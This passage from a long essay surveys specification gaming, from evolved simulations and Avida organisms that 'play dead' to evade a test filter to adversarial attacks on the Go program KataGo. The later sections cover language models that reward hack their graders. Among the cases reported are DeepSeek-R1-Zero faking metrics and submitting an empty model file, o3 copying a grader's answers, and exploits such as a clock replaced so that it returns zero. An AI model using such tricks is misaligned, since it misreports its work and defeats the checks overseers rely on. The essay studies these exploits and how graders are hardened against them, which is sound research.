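Some of the cases are hard to sort this way. The computer scientist William Punch worked with physicists who wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and used their model of the forces between atoms as the score. The best solution put all the atoms at the same point in space. Lehman and colleagues list this among the badly chosen scores, but the score was also the simulation's physics, and the team repaired the physics. The next solution broke a different physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

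The closest match to an ordinary software vulnerability comes from 1997, when Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller that would brake aircraft smoothly as they landed on a carrier. Controllers with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied forces too large for the program to store, so the values rolled over to zero, which the simulator counted as a perfectly gentle landing. Dullien would call this a weird state, because the zero in memory no longer matched the force in the machine Feldt meant to simulate.

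In another case from 1997, the faults were in other people's programs. Students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by making its first move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their record of the board to include the move, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. The move was legal, and an opponent with a better way of storing the board would have kept playing.

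### A million points at Q*bert

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (*Back to Basics*, 2018) used a very simple form of evolution to train neural networks to play Atari games. Each network had about 1.7 million adjustable numbers. At each step, the algorithm made 798 randomly altered versions of the current network, played the game with each, and combined the changes in the best 50, giving more weight to the higher scorers. It then started again from the result. The fitness function was the game's own score.

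In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and has to complete one level to reach the next. Lehman and colleagues report that one trained network completed the first level and then hopped about, seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the next level, but the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million before time ran out. The previous record was around 24,000. They add that the game's original developers did not know about the bug, though they had worked on a different version.

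The trick was unreliable, and the same network scored poorly in 22 of 30 evaluation games that differed only in their starting conditions. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why the game behaved as it did, so it is hard to say what the network would have needed to do in those 22 games.

Q\*bert does not simulate anything else, so imagining a real-world version does not help. The standard has to come from what the designers meant the game to do. They intended completing the first level to lead to the second, and the program departed from that.

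A second trick in the same game is harder to classify. The player lures an enemy to the edge of the pyramid and jumps off, and the enemy follows. The player does this repeatedly, collecting points each time. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the player loses a life with each jump but earns enough points to win an extra one. Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, instead describe a known bug in which the game fails to count the death. If the first description is right, the game follows its rules and the trick is a hack in Schneier's sense, like a tax loophole. If the second is right, the program is faulty, though the player's behavior on screen would look the same.

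### A robot that walked on its elbows

Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after being damaged. They first used a simulator to evolve a large collection of gaits, so that once damaged, the robot could try a few and quickly find one that still worked. Their algorithm grouped gaits by the share of time each foot touched the ground, and looked for the fastest gait in each group.

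One combination required each of the six feet to touch the ground 0% of the time. The team assumed no gait could satisfy it, but the algorithm found one. The simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air.

As a movement, walking on elbows is at least as odd as a tower somersaulting. Both creatures turn over, and both satisfy a numerical rule in a way its author had not thought of. But Cully's team wanted as many different ways of walking as possible, including ways that made little use of damaged feet, and walking on elbows is one of them. Sims wanted creatures that could travel under their own power, and a tower that has fallen over can't travel any further. He might have kept the tower if he had wanted a machine that only had to cross ten metres once.

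So whether an organism's behaviour is an exploit depends partly on what the experimenter was trying to achieve. The same is true of whether a simulator is faulty. Every simulator departs from real physics somewhere, and the designers of a video game may depart from it deliberately. Sims's errors were faults because he wanted creatures that moved in physically possible ways.

Whether a strategy counts as an exploit therefore depends on people's intentions, which they may not have settled in advance. In another of the stories, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so that it could not open or close, then searched for ways to move a small box. The arm evolved a way to hit the box against the gripper hard enough to force the fingers apart, so that they gripped it. Lehman and colleagues group this with the exploited bugs and write that it undermined the experimenters' intent. That is right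 if the aim was to study how an arm can push things without grasping them. But if the researchers wanted to learn how a robot might cope with a jammed gripper, the result is as valid a solution as walking on elbows.

An experimenter could also call an embarrassing result a discovery after the fact. But there is usually some evidence of what they wanted, such as the problem they set out to solve or the result they would have been willing to use. They can also tell us, as Krcah could say that he had wanted jumping, whereas the frog that snaps at pellets had no designer to ask.

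### A circuit that depended on its chip

The electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex in the 1990s is a harder case, because the people involved had different purposes. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes using a chip whose cells a computer can rewire by changing the contents of the chip's memory. Evolution set the 1,800 bits that configured a corner of 100 cells. The goal was a circuit that would give one steady output for a 1-kilohertz tone and another for a 10-kilohertz tone, without a clock to time them. Thompson tested every candidate on the chip itself rather than in a simulator.

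The score rewarded a large difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. Small quirks in the measurement would have given a little credit to useless circuits that passed the input straight to the output, so Thompson adjusted the formula to give those circuits a score of zero. He reports that without this correction, the population could not evolve beyond them.

After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly. It used only 32 of the cells, and some of those had no wired path to the output. Yet when Thompson held the outputs of these unconnected cells at a fixed value, the circuit worked worse, in one case much worse. He suggested that the cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

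The chip's makers had designed its cells to do digital logic, where a signal counts as either on or off. The evolving circuits used them as analogue components, with in-between voltages that had no meaning in the digital design. Thompson writes that evolution "does not 'know'" what the designers intended.

But Thompson wanted to find out what evolution could do with real silicon without the usual design rules, so the odd interactions were a success, and Lehman and colleagues list the circuit among the valid surprises. The circuit also did not exploit a vulnerability in the chip. The makers describe the cells as digital, but this is true only for circuits that follow certain design rules, and breaking those rules did not harm anyone's security or plans.

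A manufacturer who wanted to sell thousands of tone detectors would see the same circuit as the result of a badly chosen score, because it had adapted to one small part of one chip. When Thompson moved it to another part of that chip, its fitness dropped by about 7%, though another member of the population was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations restored full performance. It also did worse on another chip of the same type. The circuit worked perfectly across the range of about ten degrees Celsius in which it had evolved, and made occasional errors when Thompson heated or cooled it further. Temperature therefore mattered somewhat less than the usual account implies, including that of Lehman and colleagues, who write that the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab.

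As a remedy, he proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures. This would change the scoring but not the chips. He thought circuits that worked in general might then be easier to evolve than specialised ones.

### Organisms that played dead

In all these experiments, people chose a result and bred towards it. Other researchers set no target and let digital organisms compete for computing time and memory, much as living things compete for food. In one such system, Avida, each organism is a short program that copies itself. It can earn extra computing time, and so copy itself faster, by performing small calculations on numbers the system supplies.

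Charles Ofria, who directed the Digital Evolution Laboratory at Michigan State University, was studying how such organisms cope with high mutation rates. *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* confirmed a prediction that selection under those conditions favours the group of related mutants with the highest average rate of replication. An organism that copies itself more slowly can therefore beat a faster one if mutations do less damage to its descendants. Ofria wanted to study this robustness separately from the advantage of copying faster, so he needed to prevent the organisms from getting faster.

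Lehman and colleagues describe how Ofria's system paused whenever a mutation occurred and ran the mutant in an isolated test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise the mutant went back into the population. Ofria expected this to hold replication rates down, but after staying level at first, they began to rise.

He eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same numbers. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers, so they seemed not to replicate and passed the test. In the main population, where they received other numbers, they copied themselves faster than their ancestors had.

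The organisms could evolve to behave differently in the test without knowing it existed, because random mutations occasionally produce a program that does one thing when it receives a certain number and something else when it doesn't. Ofria meant his filter to stop faster mutants from spreading, but it deleted only those that ran faster in the test. This created strong selection for mutants that were fast only outside it.

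The researchers called this "playing dead". In a slightly different, earlier account in Discover (2005), the organisms stopped processing numbers during the test instead of ceasing to replicate. This would also have hidden their advantage, since they earned extra speed by processing numbers. That account ends with Ofria admitting that he could not get them to stop adapting. The story of his repairs comes from Lehman and colleagues.

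Playing dead was an adaptation in the full biological sense. It was also an exploit, because it defeated a filter that Ofria had built for a purpose. It can be both because "adaptation" describes the trait's history, while "exploit" describes its relation to what somebody wanted. Sims's falling towers were also adaptations, to a world in which speed over ten seconds determined which creatures reproduced. Ofria's filter had a designer, whereas with the rove beetle we had to use the function of the ants' check in place of a designer's intention.

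### The first repair and the coin toss

Ofria first tried to fix this by drawing the test numbers at random, as in the main environment, so that organisms could no longer use them to recognize the test. This helped, but replication rates continued to improve. The organisms now used the random numbers they received to perform the rewarded calculations only some of the time.

A simple model shows why this worked. Suppose that an organism performs a rewarded calculation with probability *r* each time it has the chance, that the test gives it one chance, and that the filter deletes it if it performs the calculation there. It passes the test with probability 1 − *r*. If it survives, it performs the calculation in the main environment a fraction *r* of the time and gains in proportion. Its expected gain, before anyone knows whether it will pass, is therefore proportional to

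*r*(1 − *r*) = ¼ − (*r* − ½)².

The squared term is never negative, so the gain is greatest when *r* is one half, where it equals a quarter. An organism that never performs the calculation always survives but gains nothing, while one that always performs it would gain the most but never survives. The expected gain is 0.09 at both *r* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.9, since the first organism usually passes but seldom benefits, and the second rarely passes but benefits greatly when it does.

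Before the repair, an organism that played dead could pass every test and still perform the calculation every time in the main environment, for a gain of 1 in the model. Randomizing the test numbers reduced the best possible gain to 0.25. Because this was still above zero, selection continued to favour evasion.

One half is the best value only under these assumptions. The system tested organisms when they mutated, so an organism that passed could have many unmutated descendants that never faced the test. Their advantage would compound over generations, making a high value of *r* more worth the risk. Suppose performing the calculation every time would double an organism's offspring, and its line then goes nine generations without another test. The line's expected size is proportional to (1 − *r*)(1 + *r*)⁹, which is greatest at *r* = 0.8.

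If every new organism carries a mutation and faces the test, organisms do better by performing the calculation less often. Let *b* be the extra offspring an organism would have if it always performed the calculation, as a multiple of its normal number. If the filter always compares it with an organism that did not perform the calculation, its expected number of surviving offspring is proportional to (1 − *r*)(1 + *br*). When *b* is more than 1, this is greatest at *r* = ½ − 1/(2*b*). When *b* is 1 or less, so that the calculation at most doubles the number of offspring, the organism does best never to perform it. With frequent enough testing, the first repair could therefore have been enough for calculations with small rewards, but not for those with large ones.

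### Why the last repair held

For his final fix, Ofria dropped the separate test. The system instead tracked replication rates along each line of descent and, as the experiment ran, deleted any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. Lehman and colleagues report that this worked.

The earlier filters tested an organism in one environment to predict how it would behave in another. Making the two environments look alike removed one way for an organism to behave differently in them, but it could still pass the test by luck and replicate quickly afterwards. The final filter measured replication directly in the second environment, so an organism could escape deletion only by replicating no faster than its ancestors, which was what Ofria wanted.

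Performing the calculation at random stops being useful when the measurement continues. If an organism has *n* chances to perform it and the filter measures all of them, the probability that it never does so is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For *r* = ½ and ten chances, that is about one in a thousand. An organism that got through this way would have gained nothing, because the calculations that reveal its advantage also produce it.

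In another experiment, randomisation was enough to stop the exploit. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted neural networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison. They changed which objects were edible in every generation so that the networks could not inherit the answer, but they always presented food and poison alternately. Networks evolved that had almost no internal connections, ignored the objects and did the opposite of whatever had last been right. This stopped working when the researchers shuffled the order, because it depended entirely on the alternation, whereas Ofria's organisms could still benefit from the difference between the test and the rest of their lives after the pattern had gone.

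The final repair was possible because Ofria controlled his organisms' whole world. Avida can record every mutation and the ancestry of every organism, and the experimenter can delete any organism. A reed warbler has to decide whether to keep a cuckoo's egg without seeing what it grows into. Ofria's aim was also unusually simple, because he only wanted to keep replication rates from rising, and a computer can measure those directly. Sims and Krcah wanted walking and jumping, so they had to find formulas for those behaviors, and each new formula could leave out part of what they meant.

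## A superhuman Go program with a learned weakness

Ofria's digital organisms evolved to exploit a filter that a person had written. Training produced the Go program KataGo, which others also exploited, but nobody had written the rule that failed.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an enemy group by filling its last liberty. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

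### How KataGo learns

David Wu published KataGo in 2019. Its neural network takes a board position and produces, among other things, a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The program then uses these outputs to search possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Training adjusted the network so that its move probabilities came closer to the moves the search had preferred, and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network then played the next games, which supplied new training data. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate that training the version they studied took the equivalent of over 15,000 days on one data-centre graphics processor. They also estimate that this version was about as strong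 as a top-100 European player when it used no search, and much stronger than the best humans when its search used 4,096 visits per move.

In practice, self-play exposes only the mistakes that a copy of the same program can exploit, so KataGo can keep a weakness even though its opponent improves whenever KataGo does. Idealised forms of self-play, by contrast, provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

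### An opponent that loses to amateurs

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. When it searched ahead, the adversary used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The team therefore needed to be able to run that network on any position, but did not need to see the numbers inside it. The adversary started out playing randomly, so it first faced early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

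The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It left a few stones inside KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed as though the game were over. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and the computer rules in use gave KataGo no points for territory containing enemy stones. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The team then added a rule that forbids KataGo from passing while it has legal moves outside its secure territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program, which was about as strong as before. This was a patch in the ordinary sense, because people wrote code that blocked the exploit.

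The team repeated the training against the patched program, and the new adversary found a different method. It builds a group, and KataGo surrounds that group with stones that join up into a large ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could still save its stones but plays elsewhere, and the adversary captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture.

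This "cyclic" adversary won all 1,048 of its games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. It won 97.3% against the unpatched version at the latter setting, so the patch did not cause the weakness. With ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The adversary used only 600 visits per move, and its training took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's.

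Yet amateurs beat the adversary easily. KataGo beats the amateurs and the adversary beats KataGo, so the adversary's success cannot come from general skill at Go. Checking for a cycle like this is a useful test for separating an exploit from an ordinary defeat. The method also meets the condition that excluded the lion chasing a gazelle, because KataGo contributes to its own defeat by building the ring.

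Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's game records and used it without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. In ordinary play, KataGo gives the extra stones. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one with a two-stone head start. The Chinese news outlet 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) that the result surprised the Go world.

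### A count that goes round in circles

Wu, posting as lightvector in an *Ars Technica* article about Go, suspects that the weakness arises because the network has learned something like a rule that starts anywhere in a group, follows its stones in every direction until they run out, and adds up the liberties and eyes along the way. On a ring the stones never run out, so this rule would count the same liberties several times.

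Suppose a ring has four liberties left and the group it is racing to capture has seven. The ring is losing the race, but if the network goes around the ring three times when counting, it gets twelve liberties, and defending the ring seems unnecessary. More search helps only partly, because the search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches.

Wu calls this account an oversimplification, but it explains why training left the weakness in place. He estimates that such a rule works in more than 99.9% of natural positions, and a miscounted ring often survives anyway, so the network was under little pressure to learn a harder rule. Cuckoo hosts that rarely meet a cuckoo are also under little pressure to reject eggs.

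Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on pairs of positions that differed by one stone, which either completed a ring or broke it. The activity diverged in a few channels of one layer. Later training against the attack changed those channels in a similar way to breaking the ring. This shows roughly where the problem appears, but not how to edit the numbers there to fix it.

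### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022 KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent, as players found more of these positions. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

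In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) continued this contest and tested two other defences.

| Defence | Win rate of the original or earlier adversaries | Win rate of a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attack positions | 0% | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| A different network architecture | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

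To test the first defence, the team attacked KataGo's own networks. One new adversary beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, in 27% at 65,536. Another adversary used an attack that did not involve rings. It led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board position stopped KataGo from recapturing. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well against deeper search. KataGo's developers added examples of both attacks to the training in February 2024. The team then trained the adversary in the table's first row, which beat the May 2024 network with a larger, more oblong ring.

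The second defence ran for nine rounds. In each round, the team trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. Games against the adversary made up 18% of KataGo's training, far more than Wu had used, because the team was willing to lose some ordinary playing strength. Each new version soon beat the adversary it had trained against in over 95% of games at 256 visits. But the ninth adversary still beat the final version in 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

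The team also trained a separate adversary that had not taken part in the nine rounds, using less than 5% as much computing as KataGo had used. It won 81% of games against the final version at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. So the defence did help, and attacking a program that searches deeply now took much more computing.

The third defence tested whether the weakness came from the network's architecture. Each layer of KataGo's convolutional network combined information from neighbouring points, so the network might have learned a local rule that fails on large groups. The team trained a Go program with a vision transformer, in which each layer can relate distant points directly. It reached roughly top-human strength, but it misjudged rings even on an 11-by-11 board. The weakness therefore doesn't require convolution, though the team doesn't rule out that a much deeper transformer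 might avoid it.

The other strong programs vulnerable to cyclic attacks, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, probably learned in much the same way as KataGo, so self-play is now a leading possible cause of the weakness. Under the CVE Program's rule for shared specifications, self-play would be at fault only if no developer could use it to build a program without the weakness, and nobody yet knows whether that is possible.

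### What has changed since 2024

A network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers has done better on a narrower test. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2024) trained two networks on a million human games, one purely convolutional and one with transformer layers between the convolutional ones. Each played the original cyclic adversary from 24 openings that already contained a ring, 30 times per opening. The adversary beat the convolutional network in 70% of games and the mixed one in 24%. But the study did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and every defence that Tseng and colleagues tested also did well against the original adversary.

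KataGo has changed too. The release notes *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) describe an experimental feature from October 2025 that helps users analyse a game. If they step forward through a line of play until KataGo finds a move it had missed, KataGo can take that move into account when they step back. KataGo's transformer network came out later in 2026. *Transformers are here*, by the analysis service AI Sensei, describes it as significantly stronger, with fewer misreadings in complicated fights.

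No one seems to have published a test of these newer networks against a freshly trained adversary. Their greater strength is weak evidence that they are safe, since KataGo was already far stronger than any human when the first adversary beat it. The 2024 transformer came from a much smaller project, so its failure is also weak evidence that the newer networks are vulnerable.

### Repairing a program by giving it more games

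The rule against early passing and the training against rings are both repairs to KataGo, but the training lacks most of what makes a software patch useful. The passing rule covers every game because the program checks it before every pass, and a programmer can read the rule to see what it forbids. The cyclic weakness has no faulty line of code to rewrite, so the developers trained the network on examples, and they could not tell from inspecting the result what the training had changed.

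They could therefore find out how much the repair covered only by testing it, and the result depended heavily on the test. The repair looked complete against the old adversary, but the new adversaries used rings with different sizes, positions and stones inside them. A human finds all of these about equally easy to defend against, but training KataGo on some of them did not reliably help it against the others.

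A newly trained adversary can fail even when the program it attacks is still vulnerable. In three of the nine rounds, the new adversary did poorly, which made KataGo look safe. But the ninth adversary later beat those three versions too, even at high visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training and that the three versions of KataGo were no more robust than the last one. An adversary's failure therefore doesn't prove that KataGo is safe. Dullien, by contrast, could prove that his plain-row server gave an attacker almost nothing, because he could reason about every state a flipped bit might produce.

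Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. A defender who wants to be safe has to do both, because the attacks must be found before KataGo can be trained against them, while an attacker needs only one that works. The ninth adversary used about a quarter as much computing as the final KataGo, counting all the training that went into each.

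Researchers face the same problem when they defend language models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. In *GPT-Red* (2026), attacking and defending models trained together, and the defenders became steadily better at resisting attacks kept out of their training. *AutoDojo* (2026) objects that an attacker acts after a defence is finished and can search again for attacks that still work. The strongest defences in its tests restricted where the inputs to a model's tools could come from, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. This makes them more like the passing rule than the training against rings.

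### Not a bug but a feature?

There is a serious argument that the cyclic weakness, which I have called a fault, isn't one. Training rewarded KataGo for winning against itself, and it did that very well. Its confident predictions about the doomed rings may also have been accurate for the games it learned to predict, which were between copies of KataGo. An opponent that made the same miscount might never have tried to capture the ring.

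The best-known version of this argument concerns image classifiers. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that these mistakes come from patterns that do help to identify objects in ordinary pictures. In a task with two labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature *f* assigns a number to each picture *x*. The feature is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero, which means it tends to point to the right label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change to every picture. A feature can be useful without being robust, and ordinary training rewards only usefulness.

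To test this, the team took photographs from a standard ten-category collection, altered each one slightly so that a classifier put it in a randomly chosen wrong category, and relabelled it with that category. A dog altered to register as a cat still looked like a dog, but its label now said "cat". A new classifier trained only on these apparently mislabelled pictures got 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled photographs right, compared with about 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every category was always relabelled as the same other category, so the visible shapes were consistently misleading. The new classifier still got 43.7% right. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real cats.

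Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a "human" phenomenon. People expect two pictures that look alike to them to get the same label, but the classifier's training did not specify this. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* puts this in software terms, saying that "the program is fine" and that the problem is a test suite that the program could pass without behaving as people wanted.

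In reply, Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) constructs adversarial examples that use no such pattern. They are quirks of one classifier, do not fool others, and are useless for training a new one. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist and claim only that useful, fragile features are enough to make a classifier vulnerable. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, they add that a model need not learn every such feature in its data. A more recent reply, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), instead attributes adversarial examples to how networks store more features than they have neurons, which would put the cause back inside the network.

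*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) agrees that the fragile features carry real information, but calls for a theory of artefacts to decide which of these features a system should rely on. That seems like the right question to me, because a feature can be predictive and still be a bad basis for a decision.

If Wu is right about how KataGo counts liberties, its method fits part of this argument well. The method is a useful feature that fails when an opponent arranges the board against it, and training put no pressure on the network to drop it. The other part of the argument does not apply to Go. Whether a barely altered dog is still a dog depends on a human judgement of similarity, but the rules of Go determine whether a ring has lost its last liberty. A Go program also doesn't have to choose between accuracy and robustness in principle, as a classifier sometimes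 must, because a perfect player would have both.

People also wanted KataGo to do more than beat itself. Enthusiasts and professionals play against it and use it to analyse their games, and its developers treated the cyclic weakness as something to repair once they learned of it. Judged by what these people wanted, the weakness is a fault and the cyclic attack is an exploit. Self-play did what its code specified, as the cash machine did, but the goal of beating itself only partly specified what it means to play Go well.

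A complete patch is hard to write. No program can play Go perfectly, so every program will misjudge some positions, and calling each of them a vulnerability would make the word useless. Tseng and colleagues therefore had to propose their own standards for a robust player. One is that nobody should be able to make it commit a losing blunder that a human would avoid, and another is that training an adversary to beat it should take a great deal of computing. KataGo clearly fails the first. The second has no natural threshold, so someone has to decide how much computing an attack must take before the program counts as repaired.

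## Language models that exploit their graders, and the repair of the graders

The rules of Go determine who wins a game, but developers who train language models to write software or analyse data have to decide what counts as success for every task. They usually write a grader, a program that inspects what the model has produced and returns a score. The model attempts many tasks, running commands and editing files, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task the grader's designer intended.

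### An empty file that passed

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero a routine machine-learning task. The model had to clean a dataset, choose the useful features, set some of the data aside for testing, train a classifier on the rest, and measure the classifier's performance. It had to submit the classifier in one file and a report of its precision, recall and F1 in another.

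To determine whether the submission was acceptable, a short program checked whether the report contained a decimal number for each of the three measures and whether a file with the classifier's name existed, but it did not open the file.

The model found this by reading the checking program. It made up three numbers that looked plausible given how common each class was in the data, wrote them into the report, and saved an empty file under the classifier's name. The submission passed every check. In its written reasoning, the model described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". Thaman caught the trick because the benchmark has another grader, out of the model's reach, that recomputes results on hidden data.

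The checking program did exactly what its code specified, like the cash machine that never verifies a customer's balance, and the fault lies in what its author left out. NIST takes a similar view of models that cheat on evaluations. It judges a result's validity by whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent, not by whether the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero found this exploit much as a human attacker would, by reading a program and working out what its author had failed to check. Sims's falling towers and KataGo's adversary came from trial and error. Training may still have made DeepSeek-R1-Zero inclined to use exploits. It was trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, and it used exploits in 13.9% of its runs on Thaman's benchmark. DeepSeek-V3, which was trained from the same base model but mainly on example answers,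 used them in 0.6%. The two models' later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive but not conclusive.

### Moving the answers out of reach

Repairing a grader resembles patching software more closely than any repair described so far does, because people wrote the grader, can say what they meant it to reward, and can change it for every future run at once.

Sometimes the repair is to remove files. In another of Thaman's tasks, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight commands. It came across a folder of the grader's own data, copied the answers and finished in two commands. The benchmark counted the run as a success because the answers were right, and as an exploit because o3 had copied them. After the folder was removed, o3 searched the log.

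Thaman combined several measures of this kind. The hardened environments hid files that the task did not require, protected those that grading depended on, checked each step separately and randomised intermediate results. Across thirteen models released in 2024 and 2025, exploits fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%. The share of tasks done correctly went from 83.2% to 82.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain. (The 6.5% is higher than the 4.6% average of the thirteen models' listed rates, perhaps because it includes linked chains of tasks, in which exploits were more common.)

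Nobody told these models to look for exploits, and none of them trained against the hardened version. The 0.8% therefore measures only how often they took a remaining shortcut, and the share of tasks that still have one may be much higher.

A model can leave a shortcut unused because the task is easy to solve honestly. Thaman also wrote harder variants of the tasks with the same shortcuts available. Successful honest runs then took a median of 23 commands instead of 12, and the exploit rate rose for all thirteen models. For o3, it rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on the standard tasks but cheated on 1.2% of the harder ones, though that rise is too small to mean much by itself.

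### Why a hacker and a fixer also need a solver

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) looked for unused shortcuts by telling three leading models to cheat on 1,968 tasks from five collections, without showing them the graders' code. The models cheated successfully on 323 tasks, or 16%.

Many of those tasks could be exploited in more than one way. One task required a virtual display that offered three screen resolutions. Models passed by installing empty packages with the right names, by starting a dummy process with the right name, or by replacing the program that reports resolutions with a script that printed the three expected lines. A patch against any one of these exploits would leave the other two usable.

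The team's remedy is a loop with three roles, each played by a language model. The hacker tries to pass the grader without doing the task. When it succeeds, the fixer edits the grader to block that trick. The solver then attempts the task honestly, and the loop keeps the edit only if the solver passes. The hacker attacks the edited grader next, and the loop repeats until the hacker finds no new tricks or the budget runs out.

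The loop needs a solver because a grader that fails every submission is impossible to hack. The team demonstrated this by accident on KernelBench, a collection of tasks in writing fast programs for graphics processors. Its grader checks that a program's output is correct, then divides the running time of a reference program by that of the submitted one. A program that takes half as long scores 2. In a well-known exploit, the submission replaces the clock function with one that always returns zero, so its running time appears to be zero and its score infinite.

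To save computing, the team checked only that one fixed reference solution still passed, instead of using a solver. The fixer blocked real exploits, but it also blocked the standard way of loading custom code onto the processor, which the task instructions demonstrate. The reference solution didn't use that method, so it still passed and nothing seemed wrong. By the eighth round, the grader rejected every test attack, but also every honest attempt by two strong models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

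In the eleventh round the fixer happened to test its own work, found the problem and narrowed the block, after which 94% of Gemini's honest attempts passed. It then copied the over-strict version back from a pool of patches that the tasks shared, and the rate fell back to zero. The team finally showed a fixer the failures and had it relax two of the defences. Honest attempts then passed 98% of the time for Gemini and 92% for Claude, and still no attacks succeeded. Before any hardening, Gemini's unaided attacks had succeeded 76% of the time and Claude's 61%.

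The shared pool did help in other ways. The grader for the task the team examined most closely got defences from 13 other tasks and none from its own. Once a fix was available for one of the hundred KernelBench tasks, it could be used for all of them.

A solver reduces the damage to honest work but doesn't prevent all of it, because a grader may accept one legitimate solution and still reject others. On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, where the loop did use a solver, unaided attacks by Gemini fell from 39% to 17%, but its honest passes also fell, from 76% to 65%. In one task, which was to repair a statistical program, the fixer added a test that compared certain intermediate values with a reference. The test stopped hackers who faked the program's success message, but it also failed solvers who had fixed the program in a different, legitimate way.

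Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often such repairs go wrong. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, wrote new tests to block known exploits in a set of bug-fixing tasks. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 wrongly rejected the correct fix. In a run that skipped checking the new tests against the correct fix, a model judge reported that seven of eight exploitable tasks were now repaired, but Rajan ran the new tests on the exploits and confirmed only one repair.

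Even the label "exploit" needs checking. Rajan told a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to pass the tests without solving the problem. When the model could not see the correct fix, 31% of the "exploits" that passed were the correct fix. This may be because fixing a small bug is sometimes the shortest way to pass.

### Repairing the same grader fifteen times

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026), by an overlapping team, adds a step before the loop begins. It moves the grader to a separate sandbox, an isolated workspace that the model cannot reach, and copies over only the files that the model was supposed to produce. It also counts the results of the earlier audit again, and the same 3,632 successful hacks now cover 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22%, presumably because the team treats overlapping tasks differently.

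A fairly weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, did the hacking and fixing on 102 Terminal Bench tasks. The stronger Claude Opus 5 then attacked the results.

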